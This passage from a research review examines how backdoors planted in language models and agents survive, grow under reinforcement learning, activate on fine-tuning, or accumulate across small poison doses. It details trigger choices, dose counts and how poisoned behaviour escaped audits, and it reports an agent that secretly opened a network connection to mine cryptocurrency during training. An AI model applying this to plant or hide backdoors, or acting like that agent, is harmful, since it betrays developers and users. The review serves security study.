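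Before poisoning the model, a P-Trojan attacker searches for a trigger that makes the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task point in similar directions. If this works, each training step that improves the clean task also maintains the backdoor, as in the approximation near the start of this section.

In the smallest model, the researchers measured a similarity of 0.6 for P-Trojan and 0.2 for the ordinary backdoor, on a scale from −1 to 1. Under the approximation, any positive similarity should strengthen the backdoor, but the ordinary backdoor's ASR fell from 100% to 70%. The researchers describe 0.2 as a conflict between the tasks, even though it is positive.

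There are at least two reasons why the approximation could fail here. The researchers measured the gradients at the output of the model's last layer instead of across all of its weights. And fine-tuning involves many steps, so its total effect on the weights isn't small. Their own theory allows for this. It puts the following limit on the backdoor's error after an update:

new L_b ≤ old L_b + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG × similarity

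Δ is the largest size the update can have, and β, υ and G are positive constants. Similarity between the gradients lowers the limit in proportion to Δ, but another term raises it by an amount that grows with the square of Δ. When Δ is large enough, the squared term outweighs the reduction and the formula no longer guarantees that the backdoor survives. This fits the result from *Thinking Wrong in Silence* described earlier, where a backdoor survived fine-tuning in small steps but often did not survive larger ones.

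Replay helped the backdoor survive even when the replayed data was clean. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, P-Trojan's ASR fell to 67% and accuracy on clean reviews fell to 81% when the researchers left the film reviews out of the second stage. Replaying clean reviews restored accuracy to 88% and raised the ASR to 100%. Freezing part of the model also gave an ASR of 100%, but the model then solved only about 10% of the programming problems.

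Replay preserved the backdoor without storing any poisoned examples, because the backdoor was tied to a skill that the developer wanted to keep. But replay doesn't preserve every backdoor. The ordinary backdoor went through the same second stage, with the same clean reviews, and ended at 10% or less.

Cui and colleagues gave the attacker full control over the model before its release, so P-Trojan is another example of a poisoned checkpoint. They don't report the ASR for an unpoisoned model that sees the optimised trigger. The fall to 67% without replay suggests that at least part of the effect came from a real backdoor that later training could weaken, but measuring the unpoisoned model's ASR would have settled the question.

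### From poisoned pretraining to a clean agent

An attacker who can only publish text on the web has far less control. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) tested whether such an attacker could still plant a backdoor that survives clean training. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained each model on clean data to act as a command-line agent.

The clean training had three stages. The first was fine-tuning, with terminal work and programming making up about half of the main dataset. The second was training on pairs of better and worse answers to safety-related requests. The third was reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

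The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. "Declarations" were ordinary prose documents stating as fact that the trigger goes with the attacker's command. "Demonstrations" were imitation chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a rare string in a block of text accompanying the user's request, and the other was a family of ordinary-looking file paths that could appear in the request itself.

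These are the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion weights:

| Poison design | Trigger | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Ordinary paths | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Declarations | Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Demonstrations | Ordinary paths | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Demonstrations | Rare string | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

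The headline figure of about 92% therefore describes the best of four combinations. It is also generous, because the researchers ran each request 32 times and counted it as a success if the attacker's command appeared at least once. In a single attempt, the command appeared 51% of the time with the ordinary paths and 2% with the rare string. Counting any success in 32 runs makes some sense for an agent that many people use all day, since the attacker may need only one success, but the result isn't comparable with the ASR in most other studies.

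The researchers suggest that declarations worked much better because demonstrations teach the model a way of responding in chats, which later training on clean chats can easily overwrite. Declarations teach it something more like a belief. Clean training shows the agent how to use its tools without contradicting that belief, so the agent can still act on it.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't show that clean training erased the demonstrations' effect, because their attack success rate was already close to zero after pretraining. The model hadn't yet learned the chat format, so the low score could mean either that the backdoor was hidden or that it had never formed.

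The gap between the two triggers is also hard to interpret, because the tests used different kinds of requests. The requests with ordinary paths were setup jobs, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately left out requests to download or install anything, so the attacker's command was a much stranger reply. Unpoisoned models never produced the command in either test, so the poison certainly caused it, but the choice of requests may explain some of the difference in strength.

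The results also depended heavily on chance. The researchers trained most of the models three times with different random seeds, and the final ASR for the middle-sized model, with declarations and ordinary paths, ranged from 24% to 84%. In a single run with the rare string, a model trained with the much smaller dose mentioned earlier, 0.0005% of the text, produced the command at least once for only 1.4% of requests.

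### Why the results differ

Some of these experiments measured ASR both before and after clean training. For those, the retention figures below are the later ASR divided by the earlier one. For the agents, the earlier ASR is the one measured after fine-tuning, because the score after pretraining is so uninformative.

| Backdoor | Clean training in between | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' latent attack | One further task of digit recognition | About 0.98–0.99 |
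| Cui and colleagues' ordinary backdoor | Film reviews | 0–0.70 |
| Cui and colleagues' ordinary backdoor | Film reviews, then maths and code | 0–0.10 |
| P-Trojan | Film reviews, then maths and code | 0.99–1.00 |
| Agents, declarations with ordinary paths | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 0.92–1.01 |
| Agents, declarations with the rare string | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 0.59–0.80 |

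The rows cover very different amounts of training, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a more persistent backdoor. The agents' figures also depend on the 32-attempt measure. When measured on single attempts, retention for the middle-sized model with ordinary paths was 0.77 instead of 0.93.

Of the factors that might determine whether a backdoor survives, the design of the attack has the best evidence. In several experiments, researchers kept the model and the later training the same, changed only the attack, and got opposite results. P-Trojan survived where the ordinary backdoor vanished, and the latent attack survived in important neurons but not in random ones. The attack on prompts outlasted Narcissus. Differences in design explain most of the apparent conflict in the literature, because the papers that report fading mainly tested backdoors that were not designed to withstand later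 training.

None of the language-model studies planted the same backdoor at different stages, so they can't show whether planting it earlier makes it more durable. The agents' backdoor survived from pretraining to the finished product, but that may be because of its design, not when it was planted. Nguyen and colleagues did vary the timing in a series of ten image tasks. In one of their systems, the attack was so persistent that timing hardly mattered. The final ASR was 99.6% when the poison arrived in the first task and 99.9% when it arrived in the last.

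The evidence on model size is mixed. With declarations and ordinary paths, the agents' final ASR rose from 13% at 0.6 billion weights to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. In the fine-tuning study, however, the ordinary backdoor lasted longest in the smallest model. That comparison is less reliable because the models came from two different families and the backdoor was weak in the largest one to begin with. Even so, it is too early to conclude that larger models always retain backdoors better. All of these models are also far smaller than leading commercial ones.

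Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how much the later data overlaps with it. The most direct remedy would be clean data that pairs the trigger with the correct response, since the model would then make errors that training could fix. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't produce such data on purpose, but it could turn up by accident if the trigger is something ordinary, like a file path. In theory, ordinary triggers should therefore be less durable than rare strings. In the agents they were more durable, perhaps because the clean data contained too few of the relevant paths to make a difference.

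Clean data that overlaps with the backdoor's *task* can either weaken the backdoor or help preserve it. Clean film reviews almost eliminated the ordinary backdoor from the two larger models, but they helped preserve P-Trojan. A developer who doesn't know which kind of backdoor is present can't tell in advance whether more clean training on the affected task will help.

The small number of rounds seriously limits all of this evidence. The image models went through as many as 20 tasks and the newsgroup classifier through ten, but the models that write text or run commands had only two or three clean stages after the poisoning. Even a retention of 0.98 per round would leave only about a third of a backdoor's strength after 50 rounds, and that assumes a constant rate, which nobody has shown.

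A low ASR after clean training is also weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. Cui and colleagues tested another backdoor, with a trigger optimised for immediate effect instead of persistence. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, its ASR fell from 100% to 4% after the clean film reviews, then rose to 17% after the maths and code. That rise is small and could be noise. The experiments by Sanderson and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues, described earlier, show more clearly that a backdoor can look weak and later become strong.

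## Can clean training make a dormant backdoor stronger?

Clean training can strengthen a dormant backdoor in at least two ways. Reinforcement learning (RL) may reward the planted behaviour because it helps the model score well, which creates a feedback loop. The attacker may also prepare a model's weights so that somebody else's harmless fine-tuning switches the behaviour on, though this is not a feedback loop.

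### How rewards strengthen a planted behaviour

RL can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. Suppose a backdoor makes a model try something unusual on one attempt in a thousand. Such an attempt will eventually turn up in training. If it earns more reward than the model's other attempts, training makes the behaviour slightly more likely. The behaviour then turns up more often, so training can reinforce it more often.

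Lai and colleagues used a common form of RL called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each prompt, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (the attempt's reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

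Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard problem. In three of them it works alone, gets the answer wrong and receives a reward of 0. In the fourth it sends the question to the attacker's server, gets the right answer back and receives a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the fourth attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training on these attempts makes the model more likely to use the server, although the attacker changed neither the problem nor the scoring rule.

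On an easy problem, all four attempts might be right. Every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce using the server. Training therefore strengthens the backdoor mainly through problems that the model would get wrong without the server.

A simplified calculation, which doesn't come from the paper, shows what this growth should look like. Let p be the share of attempts that use the server, and let D be the extra reward that they earn on average. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, their average advantage is (1 − p)D. They make up a share p of the training data, so the total push towards the server is proportional to:

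p(1 − p)D

While p is small, the push grows almost in proportion to p, so the backdoor compounds. The push is about 250 times as strong when p is 50% as when it is 0.1%. It weakens as p approaches 100%, because nearly every attempt in a group uses the server, leaving few attempts without it for comparison. The calculation predicts that p will stay low for a long time, rise suddenly and then level off.

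### From almost no calls to almost every prompt

Lai and colleagues tested the attack on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They added fine-tuning examples in which the assistant forwarded the user's question to the server before answering. The RL stage then used unmodified questions about mathematics, medicine, databases and general academic subjects, and rewarded correct answers. The server looked up each answer in public datasets and used a stronger model as a fallback.

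In the main runs, the rate of server calls on training prompts rose from almost zero to nearly 100% for Qwen and about 98% for Haiku. It reached only 40–65% in three repeat runs with Haiku, so the rate rose consistently but by varying amounts.

The habit spread less well to new material. On questions from two datasets used in neither training stage, Qwen called the server about 20% of the time and Haiku about 13%. The paper's headline range for such questions is 13–30%, and the 30% figure matches a triggered version of the attack on Qwen.

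The predicted delay also appeared. Qwen's recorded rate stayed at exactly 0% for the first 144 training steps, so a developer who inspected the first hundred would have found nothing wrong. The rate then rose to nearly 100% by step 300. Haiku's rate began to rise sharply as early as step 40.

The researchers' main evidence for the mechanism is the order of events in Qwen's run. Server calls had a higher advantage from about step 80, well before they became common. The recorded rate of calls at that point is exactly zero, which can't be right, because a behaviour that never occurs has no advantage. Presumably there were a few calls, too rare to show up in the reported rate.

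The growth is clearer in another Qwen run, which started with a stronger backdoor. Its call rate was about 2% at the start and rose sharply much sooner.

| Training step | Attempts that called the server | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6% | 52% |
| 64 | 28% | 58% |
| 96 | 81% | 91% |
| 128 | 98% | 94% |

The call rate more than quadrupled over the first 32 steps in the table, nearly tripled over the next 32, and then levelled off. Accuracy rose with it, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the server's answers rather than better reasoning. An ordinary dashboard would show this as a very successful training run.

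### The triggered version

A model that contacts an unknown server on almost every prompt is easy to catch, so Lai and colleagues also planted backdoors that contacted the server only when the prompt contained a trigger.

This trigger has to be fairly common, unlike the rare strings in many backdoor experiments, because RL reinforces the behaviour only if the trigger appears in the RL prompts. The attacker can't see those prompts, so the researchers chose a formatting instruction that recurs in public training datasets. In a separate test of nine candidate phrases before RL, long formatting phrases mostly confined the behaviour to triggered prompts, while short medical phrases hardly confined it at all.

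Both models started with a call rate of about zero on triggered prompts. After clean RL, Qwen called the server on about 30% of held-out prompts with the trigger and on none without it. Haiku reached about 73% with the trigger, after a delay of roughly 50 steps. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 95%, but this matches only the test of candidate phrases before RL.)

Haiku also called the server on about 7% of prompts without the trigger. An auditor reading 50 ordinary transcripts could expect to see three or four of these calls, so Haiku's backdoor was much less stealthy than Qwen's.

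The triggered backdoor needed far less poison than one that fired on every prompt. A few dozen poisoned examples were enough for Qwen and nine for Haiku, whereas the untriggered backdoor needed about 3,000 to reach a similar level in Qwen. The researchers suggest this is because the model tends to answer directly, and the untriggered backdoor has to overcome that tendency on every prompt, while the triggered one has to overcome it on only a few.

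### A bias that outlasts the server

The server can also teach the model new behaviour. In one experiment, it returned the correct answer along with a request to copy a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer. GRPO assigns one advantage to an entire attempt, so when Qwen copied the recommendation alongside a correct answer, training reinforced both.

Lai and colleagues then asked Qwen 103 held-out questions about which 3D printer to buy. Its mentions of the promoted brand rose from 7% to 68% during RL, while mentions of its previous favourite fell from 64% to 21%.

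They repeated the experiment with insecure code in place of the advertisement, and counted only answers in which the model had not contacted the server. With the largest dose of poison, the share of Qwen's answers containing the security flaw rose from 6% to 72%. A version of Qwen without the backdoor went through the same RL and stayed at 2%, so the RL data alone did not cause the rise. In a third model, Nemotron-3-Nano, the share rose much less, from around 10% to around 20%.

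This may be the paper's most worrying result for a model that keeps being retrained. The server calls are useful to the attacker only while the server is running, but the bias is in the weights, so the attacker could shut the server down and keep the effect.

It also shows that "clean RL" can still train a model on poisoned data. The prompts and the scoring rule were clean, but in RL the model's own attempts are the training data, and here the model copied some text written by the attacker into them. The backdoor therefore let the attacker add more poisoned data without access to the developer's datasets.

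The same attack failed on Haiku, which identified the request as an attempt to make it advertise and refused to copy the text. Its safety training didn't stop it from sending users' questions to the server, because those calls produced no obviously suspicious text to refuse. Lai and colleagues caution that an attack using a subtler bias, outside the categories a model has learned to refuse, might succeed.

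### Would anyone notice?

The researchers tried two automatic checks on a 1% sample of Haiku's training transcripts. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that looks for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 responses. None of the 13 was a server call, which is unsurprising because a request to a server isn't toxic or violent.

They then used Haiku itself as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. With the best version, only one of the 22 responses the auditor flagged was a real server call, a precision of 4.5%. The final instructions explicitly told the auditor to look for requests to outside servers, so the result is worse than the paper suggests by calling the audit generic. Precision also doesn't measure how many calls the auditor missed.

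Still, these were preliminary tests of transcript readers. The developer could instead log every network connection during training and look for unfamiliar addresses. Lai and colleagues mention that ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, opened a hidden network connection and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency during RL. Training monitors did not detect this, and the company found out from firewall alerts.

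### When the backdoor doesn't grow

**The initial backdoor has to be strong enough.** RL didn't amplify a backdoor planted with less poison, even though Qwen had the same clean data and the same 600 steps of RL. This is probably because GRPO can't reinforce calls to the server if the model never happens to make one, and training meanwhile strengthens the model's habit of answering directly. The threshold is unclear because the main text puts the failed dose at 2% of the fine-tuning data, but an appendix says that poison made up less than 1% of that data in the experiments.

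**The behaviour has to earn reward.** RL would not strengthen a backdoor that makes a model switch languages, for example, unless switching improved the model's score, and it would suppress a backdoor that led to wrong answers. The result therefore applies only to backdoors that help the model with its task, and most of those in the previous section don't.

**The attacker needs good answers.** The researchers' lookup covered every prompt in both RL and testing, which is about as favourable to the attacker as possible. They chose this setup to study the feedback without interference from wrong answers. A real attacker would have to guess which public datasets the developer uses. If the target is a leading model, the attacker might also have no stronger model to fall back on.

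The attack assumes that the poisoned fine-tuning examples resemble the later RL tasks to some extent, and that RL uses a public dataset.

**The model has to be able to reach the server.** If RL runs without outbound network access, calling the server earns nothing.

At least one leading laboratory, OpenAI, has since removed that last condition from its most advanced training. In August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was isolating riskier research jobs from the internet after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, it announced that frontier models would no longer have any internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

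OpenAI did this to contain its own models, not to keep poisoners out, but it also blocks this attack in the form Lai and colleagues tested, as long as the isolation holds. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's own AI agents found weaknesses, including new paths to the internet, when they were set to attack the barriers.

OpenAI's decision also doesn't apply to other developers, and Lai and colleagues write that developers routinely give agents network access during RL. Removing that access would be especially hard in a loop like Cursor's, since a coding agent may need the network to do its job for real users. But in that kind of loop, a correct answer from the attacker's server would be rewarded only if users liked the result.

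### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

The second route needs no reward or server, but the attacker has to control the model's weights before release. Of the entry points described earlier, only a poisoned checkpoint allows this.

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, rehearsed the victim's fine-tuning in advance. At each step of their attack, they copied the model, briefly fine-tuned the copy on general instructions, and measured how far it was from showing the planted behaviour. They then adjusted the original weights to minimise:

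a × (difference between the released model and a clean one)
+ b × (error at the planted behaviour after the rehearsed fine-tuning)
+ c × (error at the planted behaviour after random noise in the weights)

The constants a, b and c balance the three terms. The first term makes the released model behave normally. The other two move its weights to a point where a small step in any of many directions turns on the backdoor behaviour. The victim takes such a step by fine-tuning the model.

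One planted behaviour was to mention a fast-food chain. Two small models did so in 0.3% of their answers when released. After harmless fine-tuning on code, mathematics or medical questions, the rate rose to 11–65%, depending on the model and the data. Fine-tuning on general instructions left the rate below 1%, probably because that data directly taught the models to give ordinary answers.

The researchers also made a model lose its safety training in this way. It complied with 3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 90–95% after fine-tuning on the same three specialist subjects. Harmless fine-tuning weakens the safeguards of normal models too, but an untampered version of the model complied with at most 43%.

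Once fine-tuning has activated these behaviours, they appear on ordinary inputs, so they aren't strictly backdoors. Gloaguen and colleagues showed that the attacker can also tie the advertisement to a keyword, making it a backdoor that stays hidden until the model has been fine-tuned and the keyword appears in the input.

The researchers call the attack robust, but their tests gave mixed results. After fine-tuning on medical questions, the smaller model included the advertisement in 44% of its answers. That fell to 9% when the user trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which is a very common method that needs less computation. It fell below 5% at each of the other three learning rates they tried. Occasional success may be enough for an attacker who publishes a model for thousands of people to fine-tune, but an attacker targeting a single developer would need luck.

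Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to agents with up to 8 billion weights, up from a maximum of 3 billion in the original tests, in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*. With no defence, harmless fine-tuning led to harmful actions up to 94% of the time, including kinds of action that the poison had not covered. A single model could also contain several hidden harmful behaviours, and the same fine-tuning activated them all.

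### Stronger, or just visible again?

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted an ordinary backdoor in an image model and then trained the model to stop responding to the trigger. For a model that the victim then fine-tuned on clean data to classify aerial photographs, the attack success rate was 99.5% after planting, 0.01% after hiding, and 87% after the victim's fine-tuning. With four earlier methods, it was only 2–22% after the same fine-tuning.

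The clean fine-tuning mostly undid the attacker's concealment of the backdoor. It raised the attack success rate from almost nothing to 87%, but the backdoor was still slightly weaker than before the attacker hid it.

Clean training also partly revived a backdoor after an attempted repair. Jin and colleagues removed neurons that stayed inactive on clean images, which cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 87% to 20% but also cut ordinary accuracy from 92% to 61%. More clean training restored the accuracy and raised ASR to 47%. The backdoor and the useful skill seem to rely on many of the same parts of the model, so relearning the skill partly restores the backdoor. Consistent with this, backdoors survived better when the attacker had first taught the model to do the victim's task well.

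This dependence on the task is also the attack's main weakness, because the attacker has to guess what the victim will use the model for. When Jin and colleagues designed an attack for photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, the trigger changed almost none of the model's answers.

Nothing in this second route makes a stronger backdoor grow faster, so there is no reason to expect it to compound. In the one test of longer training, Gloaguen and colleagues extended the fine-tuning from 2,000 steps to 10,000, and the advertising rate fell from 44% to 31% on medical data and from 26% to 8% on mathematics. Once activated, the behaviour faded much like an ordinary one. A developer who retrains repeatedly faces most of the danger in the first rounds after adopting a new base model, and a safety test of that model before the first round could easily miss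 the backdoor.

### From one RL stage to many rounds

Reward-driven growth is different because an RL stage is a long series of small rounds, each using data from the latest model. Qwen went through 600 of these rounds, so Lai and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the bracketed term in the formula can exceed 1 for hundreds of consecutive updates, with no new poison in the prompts.

How far this carries over to retraining rounds depends on how the developer retrains. Cursor retrains so often that each round resembles a slice of one continuous RL run, so applying the finding there takes fairly little extrapolation. A developer who alternates pretraining, fine-tuning and RL over several months changes the data, the tasks and often the reward between stages. No experiment has tracked a reward-driven backdoor through such a cycle.

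Lai and colleagues also didn't test whether the habit of calling the server survives later clean fine-tuning, or further RL with the server switched off. Under GRPO, the habit probably wouldn't survive long in RL without the server. A failed call would usually earn less reward than a direct answer, so its advantage would turn negative and training would remove the habit. This penalty wouldn't apply to the biases that the server had already put into the weights.

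The call rate on the training prompts is already near 100%, so a second RL stage could hardly raise it, but the rate on held-out prompts could still rise a lot. In one of the Qwen experiments, adding two datasets to the five in the RL stage made the behaviour spread further to unfamiliar questions. Adding new tasks in each round might do the same, though nobody has tried it.

The threshold makes the outcome even harder to forecast. Suppose a round of clean fine-tuning comes between the poisoning and the first RL stage. If it weakens the backdoor so much that the model never calls the server during RL, the attack is over, but if the backdoor stays just above the threshold, one RL stage can make it stronger than it was before the fine-tuning. Two developers who start with the same poisoned model and use the same training data could get opposite results because they ran the stages in a different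 order.

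## Do small doses in successive rounds add up?

An attacker who keeps access to the training data can add a little more poison in every round, instead of relying on a single dose to survive or on rewards to strengthen it. Doses that would each fail alone can then add up to a working backdoor, if enough of the earlier poison's effect survives until the next dose.

### A worked example

This example uses the formula given earlier, with no feedback gain and a fresh dose of 1 in every round. Retention is 0.8, so each round of training removes a fifth of the backdoor's strength, and the backdoor works only once its strength reaches 3.

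| Round | Left from earlier rounds | Fresh dose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 1 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 2.36 | 1 | 3.36 |

Each round contains the same dose of poison, and one dose provides only a third of the strength the attacker needs. The first four rounds seem to have no effect, but the backdoor starts to work in the fifth.

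The strengths form a geometric series. With retention r and a dose of d in each round, the strength after n rounds is:

d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of d/(1 − r), which is 5 here. A dose of 0.5 has a ceiling of 2.5, so it would never reach the threshold.

Spreading the poison out also takes more of it. A single dose of 3 would have crossed the threshold immediately, whereas the patient attacker used a total of 5. If that attacker stops after the fifth round, one clean round reduces the strength to 2.69 and the backdoor no longer works. Keeping the strength at 3 takes a dose of 0.6 in every round. An attacker who adds a dose of 1 only in every second round never gets above 2.78.

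### Why spread the poison out at all?

A smaller dose is harder to find in any one inspection. Suppose each round brings a million new training examples and the developer reads a thousand of them at random. If the attacker puts 500 poisoned examples into one round, the developer has a 39% chance of reading at least one. If the attacker instead puts 100 into each of five rounds, the chance is about 10% per round.

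Over all five inspections, though, the chance of sampling at least one poisoned example is 39%, the same as for the single large dose, so spreading the poison doesn't help an attacker if the developer would recognise a poisoned example on sight. Spreading does help if one poisoned example merely looks odd and the developer becomes suspicious only after seeing two alike in the same sample. The chance of that is 9% for the single large dose but about 0.5% per round for the small ones, or roughly 2% over five rounds. If the developer compared odd examples across all five rounds, the chance of finding two would return to 9%.

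Testing the model itself has a similar weakness. In the worked example, a test run after any of the first four rounds would not find the planted behaviour.

### Two doses in one training pipeline

Sanderson and colleagues came closest to testing this on language models. They used Llama-3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

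The models first went through supervised fine-tuning on 24,500 example requests and answers, including 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. The researchers poisoned some of these 4,500 examples by adding the trigger to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer.

Then came preference training. To poison a pair of answers, the researchers added the trigger to the request and swapped the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. They tested two kinds of preference training:

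- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns straight from the pairs.
- In the other kind, the pairs first train a separate reward model to score answers. A form of RL called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then trains the language model to give answers that score well.

Poisoning about 90 of the refusal examples (2%) produced an attack success rate above 90% immediately after fine-tuning. Clean preference training of either kind then reduced the rate to nearly zero in all four models.

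The picture changed when the researchers poisoned the preference data too. These are their results for the smallest model with DPO:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Splitting a poisoning budget of 1.5% across the two stages worked better than using it all in either one. The split attack also reached a high attack success rate earlier in training. Sanderson and colleagues call the two doses "additive".

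The advantage over poisoning the preference data alone was only about seven percentage points. The two poisoning rates are also percentages of different datasets, so equal rates don't mean equal numbers of poisoned examples. Half a percent of the refusal examples, for instance, is only 22 or 23 examples.

The last row is more informative because its ASR is much lower than that of the 0.5% and 1% split, even though its total dose of 2.5% is larger. The later dose evidently mattered more, as the formula predicts if preference training removes much of the earlier dose's effect.

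With PPO, neither dose worked alone. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect on a model with clean fine-tuning, but it produced a strong backdoor in the larger models if 2% of their refusal examples had also been poisoned. The researchers call this pattern "complementary", and the two doses seem to cross a threshold together that neither reaches alone. The smallest model resisted even when they poisoned 10% of the pairs. The contrast with DPO may be partly due to the training method, since the PPO runs trained a small set of added weights and the DPO runs trained the whole model.

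### The single-attacker illusion

Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the false reassurance that comes from testing each attack separately. One team might show that the effect of poison in the fine-tuning data disappears after preference training. Another might show that a little poison in the preference data does nothing to a clean model. Both would be right, but a model trained on both poisoned datasets could still have a strong backdoor.

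However, the doses add up only if they strengthen the same backdoor. The researchers also simulated two attackers who knew nothing of each other and used different triggers. They scored Llama's answers with a clean reward model, which gives harmful answers lower scores. After poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned DPO, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. Using both triggers gave about the same result as the DPO trigger alone. The two attacks didn't add up, so the greater danger is one attacker who returns, or several who coordinate.

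A clean stage between two doses can also stop them from adding up. In a longer pipeline of fine-tuning, DPO and PPO, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data and the PPO preference data but left DPO clean. The clean DPO stage suppressed the early backdoor so thoroughly that the later poison couldn't revive it. When they poisoned DPO instead of fine-tuning, the backdoor lasted into PPO. An attacker who misses a round may therefore lose most of the effect of earlier doses.

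The claim that doses would also add up over repeated retraining rounds is an inference. Fine-tuning and preference training use different data and methods, and each model went through each stage only once. Sanderson and colleagues tested at most three stages, though they note that there could be more when developers repeat post-training. Doses might add up more easily over successive rounds of the same kind of training, because each would teach the same response in the same format. Their combined effect might also reach a ceiling that three stages are too few to reveal.

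The researchers left out GRPO, the RL method described in the previous section, because it can score answers by fixed rules and needs no preference labels from outsiders. Attackers then have one fewer place to add poisoned data in later rounds, but this doesn't remove a backdoor that is already in the model. Lai and colleagues showed that GRPO can strengthen one.

### What counts as a dose?

The worked example measures doses in units of strength, but an attacker has to supply actual documents. Souly and colleagues provide the best evidence on how many. In their main experiment, which covered 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after the trigger, and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but they worked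 about equally well in both.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an ASR above 80%. They also fitted a formula to these results, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

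According to this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The formula fits the data only roughly. It predicts that an ASR of 80% takes 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the number required in the experiments, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data too. In the experiments themselves, though, the amount of clean data made little difference.

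### Poison in a growing archive

These results matter most for a developer who keeps all its data and retrains from scratch each round. Suppose each round adds 10 billion tokens of web text to the archive, including 50 poisoned documents. If these are as long on average as the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, they make up 0.00084% of the new text. Poisoned documents then make up the same share of the whole archive after one, five or fifty rounds.

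A developer who watches that percentage will see no change. But the number of poisoned documents rises from 50 to 250 by the fifth round, and 250 was enough to backdoor every size of model in the experiment. Unless someone deletes the documents, they all stay in the archive (a retention of 1), so the total grows by the same amount each round, without limit.

This is an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues trained on fixed datasets. It also assumes that the documents all teach the same backdoor and get past the developer's filters. A developer who removes near-duplicate pages might delete many of these documents. The researchers don't know whether complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent, need more examples than producing gibberish does.

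Souly and colleagues describe the general problem as a growing attack surface. A larger dataset gives an attacker more places to hide poisoned data, while the amount the attacker needs stays nearly constant.

### Does the timing of the doses matter?

A developer who updates the previous checkpoint may have no archive, so the timing of the poison matters more. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of timing within single training runs, which gives some indirect evidence about separate rounds.

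Poison seems to be more effective per example when it is spread out. When the researchers put more poisoned examples into each batch (the group of examples used for one adjustment of the model's weights), it took more of them to make the backdoor work. They suspect that the weights have to be adjusted in response to poison a certain number of times. In fine-tuning, too, poison worked best when spread evenly among the clean examples.

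Pythia, an open model, was no harder to poison later in its pretraining. The researchers tested it at three points, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining to the end. With the same step size, the backdoor was strong after four fully poisoned batches at each point.

But the order of clean and poisoned data could matter in fine-tuning. In one comparison, 20 poisoned examples were enough to teach the model the behaviour when they came at the start, but not when they came at the end, after clean fine-tuning. The researchers have no good explanation, but suggest that the clean training somehow makes the behaviour harder to learn. If so, the same dose could have less effect in a later round, and the worked example's assumption of a constant dose would be too simple.

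The learning rate can also change how strong a dose is. In GPT-3.5-turbo, making the learning rate 16 times smaller raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate above 80% from 20 to 90. A lower learning rate therefore weakens each dose, although it may also help an existing backdoor survive, as discussed earlier.

### Clean training between doses

Souly and colleagues' tests of continued clean training suggest that a backdoor fades quickly at first and then more slowly. They poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining and then trained the model only on clean text. The backdoor's ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps would lower it about as much as going from 10 to 100.

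This differs from the worked example, in which every round removes the same fraction. If the pattern held over many rounds, old poison would fade more slowly than fresh poison, and repeated doses could build up further than you would expect from the first round's retention figure.

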